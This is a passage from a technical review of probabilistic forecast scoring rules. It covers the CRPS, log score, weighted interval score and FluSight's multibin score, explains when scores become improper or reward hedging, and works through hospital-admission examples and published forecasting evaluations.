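Zeros are the main practical problem because they have no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number before taking the log. The resulting function is still increasing, but the choice of constant affects the ranking. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations got the largest weight. The Hub's baseline model scored poorly on the log scale because some of its intervals reached down to zero, and an interval from 0 to 20 is extremely wide in relative terms.

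Bracher and colleagues defend the ordinary scale. They think forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The two positions differ on which errors matter, but an honest forecast has the best expected score on either scale, so forecasters need not know which one the organiser will choose.

The function can use only information known at the time of the forecast. It can divide by the population, or by last week's count to turn a forecast of cases into a forecast of growth. Growth between two future weeks is harder to score, because both counts are uncertain and the quantiles for each week do not determine the quantiles of the ratio of the counts.

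The order of taking logarithms and computing the CRPS also matters. Bosse and colleagues took a lognormal outcome whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, and looked for the forecast with the best expected score. The best forecast had the true standard deviation of 1 when they took logarithms first, but 0.9 when they computed the CRPS first and then took its logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS shrinks large penalties and magnifies the gain from a very small one, so an overconfident forecast can score better on average.

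### Dividing by the observed value

Dividing each score by the outcome, to get a relative error, makes it improper. Each outcome y then counts in the expected score with its probability divided by y. Up to a constant, this is the expected score under an altered distribution that favours small outcomes. Because the original score is proper, the best report is this altered distribution, not the forecaster's own. Gneiting proved the general result for any weight that depends on the outcome. The absolute percentage error is a special case, and its best forecast is the median of the altered distribution.

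Suppose a forecaster believes that 50 patients will arrive with probability 0.4 and 200 with probability 0.6. Dividing each probability by its outcome gives 0.008 and 0.003, which become 0.73 and 0.27 when rescaled to sum to 1.

| Reported probability of 50 patients | Expected CRPS | Expected CRPS divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | 36.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 52.1 | 0.33 |

Dividing by the observed outcome rewards a forecaster for reporting that the quieter day is more likely. Dividing by the forecast instead rewards forecasts that are too high. In one of Gneiting's examples, the outcome had a true mean of 1, but the point forecast with the lowest expected relative error was between 2.4 and 3.4, depending on how heavy the tails were.

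Dividing a total score by the total of all outcomes, as the GIFT-Eval leaderboard does within each dataset, causes a milder distortion. It should shrink in large datasets, where no single outcome changes the total much. Counting only the days with extreme outcomes causes a severe distortion, since it gives every other day a weight of zero. The section on giving the tail more weight covers this case.

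### The FluSight scores

The US influenza contest FluSight changed the log score in two ways, and both made it improper. Forecasters gave a probability for each of a set of bins. For the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, the bins were 0.1 percentage points wide up to 13%, with one more for everything higher. The first change was the cut-off mentioned earlier, which caps the penalty at 10.

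Under the cap, a forecaster can gain by giving an unlikely bin no probability. If the bin's honest probability p is small, reporting zero raises the expected penalty by p(10 + ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm, but spreading the freed probability over the other bins lowers it by about p. The forecaster therefore gains whenever ln p is below −9, which means p is under about 1 in 8,000. The largest gain from any one bin is about 0.00005, so with 131 bins the total cannot exceed 0.006 per forecast. This hardly affects a ranking, but it gives forecasters an incentive to report that very unlikely outcomes are impossible.

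The other change, the multibin log score, did more damage. It counted the probability in the observed bin together with that in its neighbours, five on each side for the illness measure and one week on each side for the timing of the season. The organisers wanted to credit forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes, and the score also reacted less to later corrections of the data. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2019) shows that the forecast with the best expected score can differ from what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability one third. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.27, while claiming certainty about week 4 gives a penalty of zero whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak.

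Apart from a constant, the multibin score is the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, made by spreading each bin's probability equally over that bin and its neighbours. The log score is proper, so forecasters do best when the blurred forecast matches their belief, which means the reported forecast must be sharper than the belief. The best report can even give no probability to the week the forecaster thinks most likely. If the belief gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth each, the best report puts half on week 3, half on week 5 and nothing on week 4.

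Bracher then applied this strategy to the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season, treating each forecast as the team's true belief. The altered forecasts had better average penalties for all seven targets:

| Target | Original forecasts | Altered forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness one week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
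| Three weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Week of onset | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Week of peak | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Height of peak | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Bracher doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but warned that tuning a model on past data to improve its score could have the same effect without anyone noticing. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*, by a group that combined several teams' models, reports that nobody altered its forecasts to game the score, but that the group tuned its combined forecasts on the multibin score, the practice Bracher warned about. FluSight returned to scoring only the observed bin from the 2019/20 season, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. A proper score can also give credit for near misses. Among 26 models from the 2016/17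 season, Bracher and colleagues found that the WIS, which is proper, agreed remarkably well with the multibin score.

### Filling in a distribution after the fact

A proper score becomes improper if the analyst applies it to a forecast that the forecaster did not make. This happens when an organiser collects only quantiles and an analyst later applies a score that needs the whole distribution. Gerding and colleagues faced this problem in scoring COVID-19 forecasts by how well they would have divided scarce supplies among US states. They drew a smooth curve through the 23 submitted quantiles and added normal tails that matched the two outermost quantiles at each end.

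Suppose a forecaster believes that admissions are lognormal with median 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Their honest quantiles at levels 0.975 and 0.99 are 266 and 320. A normal tail through those two points puts the 0.999 quantile at 432, while the forecaster's own is 469. If the analyst scores the decision of a buyer at level 0.999, the honest forecaster is scored on a stock of 432 beds, though they would have recommended 469. Falsely reporting 332 at level 0.99 would have raised the filled-in curve to 469 at level 0.999 and earned a better expected score. Gerding and colleagues found that such discrepancies are fairly small between the submitted quantiles but may be severe beyond them.

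If organisers announce the score and the filling-in method beforehand, the procedure is proper, because forecasters can choose the list that leads to their preferred decision. But that list does not have to contain their true quantiles. In the supplies problem, a team could enter its preferred allocation for each state as the median, even if its real median were lower. Gerding and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers ask for the recommended allocations directly.

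## What the scores charge for a forecast that is too wide or too narrow

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the proper score used. The CRPS and the log score differ predictably in how they penalize forecasts that are too wide or too narrow.

### Twice the spread and half the spread

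Suppose that admissions again follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Two forecasters both centre their normal forecasts at 100, but one reports a standard deviation of 40 and the other 10. If s is the reported standard deviation and σ the true one, the expected excess under the CRPS, ∫ (F − G)² dx, comes to

(√(2(s² + σ²)) − s − σ) / √π,

and the expected excess under the log score is

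ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½.

With σ = 1, the excess CRPS is 0.092 for a forecast of 2 and 0.046 for a forecast of ½. The excess log score is 0.32 and 0.81. For the hospital:

| Reported standard deviation (truth 20) | 5 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess CRPS (beds) | 2.34 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 9.38 |
| Excess log score | 6.11 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

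The forecaster who reports a standard deviation of 10 gets the better CRPS, and the one who reports 40 gets the better log score. The narrow forecast has the better CRPS because the buyers behind the score make smaller stocking errors with it. For example, the buyer at level 0.9 should stock 25.6 beds more than the mean, but would stock 25.6 too many with the wide forecast and 12.8 too few with the narrow one. The log score is worse for the narrow forecast because its density falls quickly away from the centre. If 140 patients arrive, the narrow forecast has a log score of 11.2 and the wide one 5.1, where lower is better.

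The CRPS ranking does not hold for every buyer. Buyers at levels between about 0.04 and 0.96 do better with the narrow forecast, except the median buyer, who stocks 100 beds either way. Buyers outside that range do better with the wide one. For example, if a missing bed costs a hundred times the price of a bed, a buyer pays an average of 244 a day with the narrow forecast and 193 with the wide one.

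The narrow forecast scores better on the CRPS under two conditions. The first is that the errors in spread are equal as ratios, such as half and double. If one forecaster reports a standard deviation of 10 beds and another reports 30 when the true value is 20, each is off by 10 beds, and the wider forecast scores better, with an excess of 0.56 against 0.92. The second condition is that the centre is about right. If both of the original forecasters centre their forecasts at 120, the excess is 7.6 beds for the narrow forecast and 5.3 for the wide one.

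### Why this holds for every scale family

In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove that the CRPS has this preference in every scale family. A scale family is the set of distributions you get by multiplying one random quantity by each positive number. The proof uses two properties of the expected excess ∫ (F − G)² dx.

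- It is symmetric, so exchanging the forecast and the truth does not change it.
- It grows in proportion to the scale. If every value in both distributions doubles, the excess doubles.

By symmetry, a forecast of 40 when the truth is 20 has the same excess as a forecast of 20 when the truth is 40. That second case is a forecast of 10 when the truth is 20, with every number doubled, so its excess is twice as large. In general, a forecast that is too wide by some factor has an excess that many times as large as one that is too narrow by the same factor. In the table, 9.38 is four times 2.34. (The normal example scales distances from 100 rather than from zero, but the CRPS ignores a shift of all values.)

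The quadratic score, which is also proper, compares densities instead of cumulative curves. Its excess is symmetric too, but it shrinks as the scale grows, so by the same argument the forecast that is too wide gets a better score than the one that is too narrow.

For some quantities, the scale also sets the mean. If lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 days, an exponential forecast with a mean of 8 days has an excess CRPS of 0.67 days, and one with a mean of 2 days has 0.33 days. The CRPS therefore penalises underestimating such a quantity by a given factor less than overestimating it by the same factor. Taking logarithms before scoring removes this difference, because a factor then becomes a shift, and the CRPS penalises equal shifts up and down equally, whatever the shape of the distribution.

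However, a log-scale CRPS weights the threshold x by 1/x, so it no longer penalizes shifts on the original scale equally. Buchweitz and colleagues show that no choice of weights penalizes both shifts and factors equally, except a weight of zero everywhere. Equal penalties for shifts require the same weight at every threshold, while equal penalties for factors require weights proportional to 1/x.

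### Where the log score changes direction

The excess of the log score is not symmetric, so it needs a separate proof, which Buchweitz and colleagues give for exponential families. The log score penalizes an overestimated scale less than an underestimated one if the distribution is normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull or gamma. The same is true of the spread of a lognormal distribution on the log scale.

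The asymmetry reverses for the inverse gamma distribution, which is the distribution of the reciprocal of a gamma variable. The excess log score stays the same when both distributions undergo the same one-to-one transformation, and taking reciprocals turns an overestimated scale into an underestimated one. For the Cauchy distribution, overestimating and underestimating the scale by the same factor give the same excess log score.

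It also flips for the rate of a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts. If the true rate is 100 patients, a forecast of 200 has an excess log score of 30.7 and a forecast of 50 has 19.3. It flips for some parameters that control a distribution's shape too, but there an underestimate can be the more cautious forecast. For example, a Pareto distribution with a lower shape parameter has a heavier tail, so the forecast that allows for more extreme values again gets the better log score. In all these cases, the log score's penalty is largest when outcomes land where the forecast's density falls off fastest.

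### Forecasts of deaths, sales and temperatures

Buchweitz and colleagues tested whether these preferences change real rankings. They used forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in each US state, made one to four weeks ahead, that teams submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub between April 2020 and March 2023. To get full distributions, they constructed a density between the submitted quantiles and added exponential tails that matched the two outermost quantiles at each end.

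They then compared ten leading forecasters. For each state, date and horizon, they ranked the forecasters who had submitted a forecast, divided each rank by the number of forecasters, and averaged the results. This keeps the large states from dominating the comparison and allows for missing forecasts. In an earlier evaluation of the Hub, only 28 of 71 forecasters had submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

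The Hub's combined forecast ranked first under both scores. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, one of the four forecasters with the lowest variance, ranked sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS. OliverWyman-Navigator, one of the four with the highest variance, ranked fourth under the log score and eighth under the CRPS. On average, the four with the highest variance ranked 2 places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the lowest variance ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS than under the log score. No forecaster in either group differed in the opposite direction.

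Among the 50 best of almost 900 teams in the M5 retail sales competition, those with the widest forecasts again ranked higher under the log score, and those with the narrowest ranked higher under the CRPS.

These rankings show which forecasters gave wide distributions, but not whether those distributions were too wide, because nobody knows the true ones. The log scores also depend on tails that the analysts supplied. A test on 30 climate models avoids the first problem by using the record of observed temperatures as the truth. For monthly maximum temperatures in summer at 3,055 places, Buchweitz and colleagues shifted each model's distribution to the observed mean and then inverted the error in its spread, so that a distribution 1.5 times too wide became 1.5 times too narrow. The inversion improved the average excess CRPS of all 30 models where they had been too wide, and the average excess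 log score of all 30 where they had been too narrow.

### Does the proof carry over to the WIS?

Only half of the CRPS proof carries over to the WIS. The WIS still grows in proportion to the scale, but its expected excess is not symmetric when the list of levels is fixed. At a single level, the excess is the area between the true curve G and a horizontal line at that level, so it depends on the shape of G and not on the shape of F. The CRPS is symmetric only because it averages over all levels.

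At level 0.99, the direction is the opposite of the CRPS's. Each bed stocked beyond the true quantile adds at most 0.01 to the expected quantile loss, because G has almost reached 1 there, while G falls away much faster below the quantile. Whether the WIS prefers the narrow forecast therefore depends on the list:

| Levels | Excess for 40 (too wide) | Excess for 10 (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| All levels (CRPS) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
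| Nine deciles | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 23 levels | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| M5, nine levels | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Median and 95% interval | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The figures are in beds, for normal forecasts with the right centre, a true standard deviation of 20 and equal weights. With the common lists of quantile levels, the score still favours narrow forecasts, but less so when the list has more levels near 0 and 1. If an organiser asks only for a median and a 95% interval, the score favours wide forecasts instead. Buchweitz and colleagues leave quantile-weighted versions of the CRPS to future work.

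### Hedging when the future may differ from the past

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) states the usual claim for proper scores, that forecasters optimise their expected score by issuing what they believe. Buchweitz and colleagues ask what happens when the distribution a forecaster settles on could be wrong.

In this set-up, the forecaster knows the past distribution exactly, but its scale may change before the next outcomes arrive. The forecaster knows only that the scale is as likely to grow by any given factor as to shrink by it, and must choose one distribution from the same scale family. For example, the standard deviation might always have been 20 and be equally likely to be 10 or 40 next season.

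| Report | Average CRPS (beds) |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | 15.48 |
| Normal, standard deviation 22.9 | 15.44 |
| Equal mixture of normals with standard deviations 10 and 40 | 15.28 |

Under the CRPS, the best normal forecast has a standard deviation of 22.9, so the forecaster gains by reporting more spread than the past data show. The CRPS favors narrow forecasts when the true spread is fixed, but here the forecast is fixed and the true spread varies. If the forecast's standard deviation is 20, the penalty is 1.83 beds when the true value is 40 and 0.92 beds when it is 10, so widening the forecast reduces the larger penalty. Under the log score, the best normal forecast has the average of the possible variances, which here gives a standard deviation of 29.2. Whether to widen or narrow depends on the score. For exponential distributions, Buchweitz and colleagues prove that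 a forecaster should widen under the CRPS and narrow under the quadratic score.

This is consistent with the usual claim. If a forecaster thinks that 10 and 40 are equally likely, the mixture is what they believe, and no other report has a better expected score. The mixture gains 0.20 beds over the unhedged forecast, while the hedge gains 0.04. Buchweitz and colleagues accept that the mixture is best, but argue that forecasters rarely know the probabilities it requires. Their result therefore matters for a team whose model can produce only one kind of distribution, or that suspects a change but cannot put probabilities on it. Such a team can improve its score by adjusting the model's output, so an organiser cannot assume that the reported spread is what the model produced.

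### Splitting a mean score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A poor mean CRPS may come from a wrong spread, from a lack of information, or from a quantity that is hard to forecast. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, separate these causes by comparing three averages over the same days:

- A, the mean CRPS of the forecasts as issued,
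- B, the mean CRPS of the forecasts after recalibration,
- C, the mean CRPS of a forecast that is the same every day, namely the distribution of all the observed outcomes.

Miscalibration is A − B, the improvement from recalibrating the forecasts. Discrimination is C − B, the advantage that the recalibrated forecasts have from telling days apart. Uncertainty is C, which depends only on the outcomes. The mean CRPS is then

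miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose admissions have a mean of 90 on half the days and 110 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 20 on every day. Three forecasters are scored over many days. Two know which days are busy but report the wrong spread, and the third issues the long-run distribution every day.

| Forecaster | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
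|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the busy days, reports 40 | 13.12 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 12.64 |
| Knows the busy days, reports 10 | 12.20 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 12.64 |
| Same forecast every day | 12.64 | 0 | 0 | 12.64 |

The first forecaster has the worst score but useful information. Correcting the spread would lower the score to 11.28, the best possible, while the third forecaster has nothing to correct.

Recalibration is easy here because each informed forecaster issues only two distributions. The analyst replaces each one with the distribution of outcomes on the days when the forecaster issued it. In real data, almost every forecast is different, so this method would replace each forecast with its single outcome. B would then be zero, and the whole score would count as miscalibration.

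Arnold and colleagues avoid this with isotonic distributional regression. The method finds the distributions, one per day, with the lowest mean CRPS, subject to one constraint. If every quantile of Monday's forecast is at or below the same quantile of Tuesday's, the same must hold for the recalibrated distributions. The constraint makes the method pool similar days, and the method has no settings to tune. The method also guarantees that miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, which Hans Hersbach's older split for ensembles does not.

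For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport from a 52-member ensemble, the mean CRPS was 0.75, with uncertainty of 1.21, miscalibration of 0.34 and discrimination of 0.80. The ensemble was therefore informative, but almost half of its score came from miscalibration. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.41 on these days, which is an optimistic estimate for new days because the recalibration uses the same outcomes that it is scored on.

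The method fails if it can order only a few pairs of forecasts. The curves of two normal forecasts with different standard deviations always cross, so strictly speaking neither forecast is higher. Arnold and colleagues therefore set each curve to 0 below a value a and to 1 from a value b upwards. All the outcomes lie between a and b, and the analyst moves a and b apart until the cut changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. Normal forecasts with means 100 and 120 and standard deviations 20 and 22 cross at −100 patients, which is below a, so the cut makes them comparable. With means 100 and 105 and standard deviations 20 and 30, they cross at 90, which is between a and b, so they stay incomparable.

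### The same split for intervals

*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* applies the recipe to the interval score. One interval counts as higher than another if both of its ends are at least as high, so two intervals can be ordered unless one is nested inside the other. The paper recommends at least about 500 cases. It plots miscalibration horizontally and discrimination vertically, with diagonal lines of equal score, so the best forecasters are at the top left.

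The paper tests the split on 1,000 simulated cases, using the earlier set-up in which one forecaster knows the mean μ of each round. Each forecaster issued 90% intervals:

| Forecaster | Coverage | Interval score | Average width | Average width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 88% | 4.23 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Same forecast every time | 91% | 5.92 | 4.65 | 4.56 |
| Centre one unit too high or too low, at random | 73% | 6.55 | 3.29 | 3.86 |
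| Centre at −μ instead of μ | 56% | 14.55 | 3.29 | 4.56 |

The change in width shows whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow, which the miscalibration term alone does not show. The third forecaster's intervals were too narrow given the information they were based on. The last row shows a limit of the method. That forecaster knows μ, but the forecasts go down when the outcomes go up, and recalibration cannot reverse the order, so the discrimination term is zero.

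The split also shows differences that coverage and width miss. On a dataset of comments on Facebook posts, with 8,190 test cases, two neural-network methods had nearly the same coverage, 90% and 89%. The first had narrower intervals, 1.11 against 1.57 on average, but a worse interval score, 6.17 against 4.34. On a set of 433 school results, most methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they did worse than a single fixed interval. One of them, a locally adjusted ridge regression, had high miscalibration and high discrimination, probably because only 51% of its pairs of intervals were comparable.

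For the WIS, the analyst can recalibrate all the quantiles in the same way, and the terms approach those of the CRPS as the number of quantiles grows.

### Shift and dispersion

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits the expected excess into a part due to the wrong centre and a part due to the wrong spread. The method requires the true distribution, or a long enough record of outcomes to approximate it.

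It compares every central interval of the forecast with every central interval of the truth. The shift part measures how far one interval has to move to lie inside the other, with an extra penalty if they do not overlap. The dispersion part measures how much one interval has to stretch or shrink to match the other's length, but only if the lengths are inconsistent with the probabilities, as when the forecast's 50% interval is longer than the true 60% interval. Averaging over all pairs gives four numbers that add up to the excess, one each for forecasts that are too high, too low, too wide and too narrow.

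For normal distributions, the dispersion part is the formula at the start of this section, and the shift part is the rest. If the truth has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, three forecasts centred at 120 compare as follows:

| Reported standard deviation | Excess CRPS (beds) | Shift | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The penalty for the same misplaced centre is about half as large for a wide forecast as for a narrow one. When the centre is misplaced, the forecast with the right spread scores slightly worse than the one with twice the spread.

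If a single outcome replaces the true distribution, the method gives the earlier split of the CRPS into dispersion, underprediction and overprediction. All four parts of the excess are zero when the forecast is right, unlike the parts of that split.

Resin and colleagues also show that the CRPS penalizes errors of spread only lightly. They compare the excess CRPS with the area between the two curves, ∫ |F − G| dx, which equals the average distance between corresponding quantiles of the two distributions. They prove that, for normal distributions, dispersion never accounts for a larger share of the excess CRPS than of this area. For the last forecast in the table, dispersion accounts for 34% of the excess and 68% of the area.

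They found the same pattern when they compared 29 climate models' distributions of monthly maximum summer temperatures over Europe from 1979 to 2005 with observations in 136 grid cells. Most models were consistently too hot or consistently too cold, and their distributions were wider than the observed ones. For some models, the excess width made up a substantial part of the area between the curves but a largely negligible part of the excess CRPS.

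## What the scores charge for a wrong tail

The hospital's forecast could match ordinary admissions perfectly but be badly wrong about rare days because it leaves out an outbreak that happens three or four times a year. The errors of spread covered in the last section affect the whole distribution, but an error in the tail alone matters mainly to buyers at extreme levels. The penalty for a tail error therefore depends on what one of those buyers pays.

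### The cost of a misstated quantile

Let q be the true quantile at level τ, and suppose the forecaster states a different value, x. Chen and Ma's formula for the extra loss from a small sample also applies to this error. The expected quantile loss rises by the area between G and the horizontal line at height τ, from q to x. If x is too high, the buyer owns extra beds. The extra bed at position t adds 1 − τ to the loss when it goes unused and subtracts τ when a patient needs it, so on average it adds G(t) − τ.

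Since G never exceeds 1, each bed above the true quantile adds at most 1 − τ. Overstating a quantile by d therefore costs at most (1 − τ)d, which at level 0.99 is a hundredth of the error. Understating it costs more, because G falls away quickly below a high quantile. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an error of one unit adds the following to the expected quantile loss:

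| Level τ | Quantile one unit too high | Quantile one unit too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.127 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.005 |

For the planner, one unit is 20 beds. Misplacing the median by 20 beds raises the expected quantile loss by 3.7 beds. At level 0.99, where the true quantile is 146.5 beds, a forecast of 166.5 raises it by 0.13 beds and a forecast of 126.5 raises it by 0.59.

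These penalties look small only because the quantile loss is measured in units of L, the loss per missing bed. A buyer at level 0.99 who pays 1 per bed loses 100 on each missing one. For that buyer, the two errors cost 13 and 59 a day, compared with a best possible average cost of about 153. In the crowd of buyers behind the CRPS, everyone loses 2 per missing bed, so the buyer at level 0.99 pays only 0.02 per bed, and errors cost that buyer very little. If the planner's forecast is right, the buyers above level 0.9 contribute 3.5% of the expected CRPS. Those above level 0.99 are 1% of the crowd and contribute 0.05%.

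### One per cent of the probability in the wrong place

Suppose again that the truth is standard normal. A forecaster gives 99% of the probability to the true distribution and 1% to a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. At every threshold, the forecast's cumulative probability differs from the true one by 1% of the gap between the wide and narrow normals. The expected excess CRPS is the integral of the squared differences, so it is 0.01², or 0.0001, times the excess for the wide distribution alone, which is 1.81 by the formula for normal forecasts. The wrong tail therefore adds only about 0.0002 to an expected score of 0.56.

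The expected excess in the CRPS is the same whether a forecast adds a wide part that does not exist or omits one that does. Omitting it is usually more dangerous. A forecaster who does so puts the chance of a value more than 5 away from the centre at about one in 1.7 million, when it is really about one in 160. The log score distinguishes the two mistakes, with an expected excess of 0.007 for adding the wide part and 0.43 for omitting it.

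The scores for single outcomes show how this happens:

| Outcome | CRPS, plain normal | CRPS, with 1% wide part | Log score, plain normal | Log score, with 1% wide part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.237 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.437 | 2.421 | 5.42 | 5.35 |
| 8 | 7.436 | 7.391 | 32.9 | 8.1 |

Even when the outcome is 8, the CRPS of the forecast that allowed for such values is only 0.04 better. Both forecasts put about 99% of their probability near zero, and the CRPS mostly measures how far the outcome is from there.

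Averaging over a few hundred days would not reveal the difference either. If outcomes follow the plain normal distribution, the daily gap between the two forecasts' CRPS has a standard deviation of about 0.0035, nineteen times its mean, so the average gap takes about 1,500 independent days to reach twice its standard error.

In the hospital, the same kind of omission can be very expensive. Suppose an outbreak occurs on 1% of days. Admissions on those days follow a normal distribution with mean 400 and standard deviation 50, and on all other days they follow the planner's usual distribution. One forecaster issues the true mixture, while another ignores outbreaks and always issues the usual distribution.

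| Average over all days | Includes outbreaks | Ignores outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS (beds) | 14.03 | 14.06 |
| Log score | 4.48 | 5.57 |
| Cost to a buyer at level 0.9 | 162.4 | 162.4 |
| Cost to a buyer at level 0.999 | 488 | 2,549 |

Each bed costs 1 here, so a missing bed costs 10 for the buyer at level 0.9 and 1,000 for the buyer at level 0.999. Ignoring outbreaks makes the CRPS 0.2% worse. It barely affects the buyer at level 0.9, because the 0.9 quantile is about 126 beds whether or not the forecast includes outbreaks. The buyer at level 0.999 should stock 464 beds but stocks only 162, and pays more than five times as much as a result.

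### Small probabilities at one threshold

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of yes-or-no forecasts at every threshold, and a wrong probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of its difference from the true one. Suppose demand exceeds some threshold on one day in a thousand. One forecaster says one in 500, and another says one in a million. Both are off by about 0.001, so both raise their expected Brier score by about 0.000001. The increase in the expected log score depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and it is 0.0003 for the first forecaster and 0.0059 for the second.

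The difference may be the right measure for someone choosing one stock level with a fixed price and a fixed loss. If a bed costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, a buyer should not buy one for a one-in-a-thousand event, and they would make that decision with either forecast. But someone deciding whether to build a reserve ward multiplies the probability by a very large loss, so their expected loss would be wrong by a factor of two with one forecast and by a factor of a thousand with the other.

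### Beyond the last quantile of the WIS

The WIS gives extreme levels somewhat more influence than the CRPS does, up to the most extreme levels on its list. With the planner's forecast and the 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the 0.99 quantile alone contributes about 0.5% of the expected WIS, ten times the share that all levels above 0.99 contribute to the CRPS. Even so, a forecaster who understated that quantile by 20 beds and got the other 22 right would raise their average WIS only from 10.1 to about 10.12 beds.

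The WIS does not depend on the part of the forecast beyond the outermost levels, as the earlier example of two forecasters with the same list showed. Once the outcome is above every listed quantile, each further patient adds exactly 1 to the WIS and almost exactly 1 to the CRPS. For the planner's list, the WIS is then the number of patients minus 115, so it is 65 if 180 patients arrive and 285 if 400 arrive. Because the WIS measures only the distance between the outcome and the listed quantiles, a forecaster who had warned of 400 patients in the last 1% would score no better than one who had given the same list without that warning.

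### An outcome of 190

Bracher and colleagues use two forecasts to show how the log score and the WIS can disagree when an outcome lies far in the tail. Both forecasts are negative binomial distributions, a common choice for counts. One has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the other has mean 80 and standard deviation 26.8. The outcome is 190.

| Forecast | 95% quantile | Log score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
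| Mean 60, standard deviation 31 | 118 | 9.37 | 103.9 |
| Mean 80, standard deviation 26.8 | 128 | 9.69 | 87.8 |

The lower forecast has the better log score because its tail is slightly heavier. It gave the observed value, 190, a probability of 8.5 in 100,000, compared with 6.2 in 100,000 for the higher forecast. The higher forecast has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that if the number were hospital beds, the higher forecast would have been more useful, since a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118. A buyer at level 0.95, who pays 1 per bed and loses 20 on each missing one, would have had a total cost of 1,368 with the higher forecast and 1,558 with the lower.

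One outcome is weak evidence of which forecast is better overall. The example also does not show that the WIS handles tails well, because both forecasts failed and the WIS gave the better score to the one that failed by less.

They found the same disagreement in real forecasts when they scored 26 models from the 2016/17 season of the FluSight influenza contest, averaging over weeks, regions and horizons of one to four weeks. Two models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, did comparatively well on the WIS, the CRPS and the absolute error of the median, but exceptionally badly on the log score, even with its penalty capped at 10. Their centres were rather accurate, but their distributions were too sharp and their tails too light. The same three models ranked highest on every score.

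### Which kind of charge to prefer

Bracher and colleagues prefer scores that depend on distance for a new epidemic. With little past data, even careful forecasters will sometimes be far off, and a few such misses can decide a comparison under the log score. Capping the penalty would prevent this but make the score improper. They also cite Robert Winkler's view that scores depending only on the probability of the observed value suit inference, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. The buyer's problem supports this, since being 62 beds short is better than being 72 short.

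The argument for the log score is that giving an event no probability is a different kind of mistake from calling it unlikely. If the event happens, the log score gives the first forecast an infinite penalty, while the CRPS may score the two almost the same. Bracher and colleagues accept that the CRPS may seem lenient in some settings, and that the log score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast can have severe consequences.

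### Why no proper score settles the matter

The log score was much better than the CRPS at detecting a missing wide part. Another proper score, or the CRPS with more weight on large values, might therefore measure tails reliably, but several theorems limit how reliable such scores can be.

Tail equivalence is a strict standard for having the same tail. It requires two distributions to have the same upper limit, and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x to approach a positive, finite number as x rises towards that limit. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, study the weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap at each threshold by a weight chosen in advance. They prove that for any true distribution and any tolerance, however small, some forecast that is not tail equivalent to the truth has an expected score within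 that tolerance of the best possible one.

Their construction keeps the true distribution up to some high value u and replaces everything above it with a thinner tail. For the ordinary CRPS, the expected excess is then at most

2 × (probability of exceeding u)² × (average amount by which outcomes above u exceed it).

For the planner, with u at 146.5 beds, that probability is 0.01 and the average amount is 6.8 beds, so the excess is at most 0.0014 beds for any thinner tail the forecaster chose. The bound shrinks to zero as u increases. Weights change how the average amount is measured, but the bound still shrinks to zero if that average is finite.

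Taillardat and colleagues also work through an example with larger errors. The truth is a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold, and the forecasts belong to the same family:

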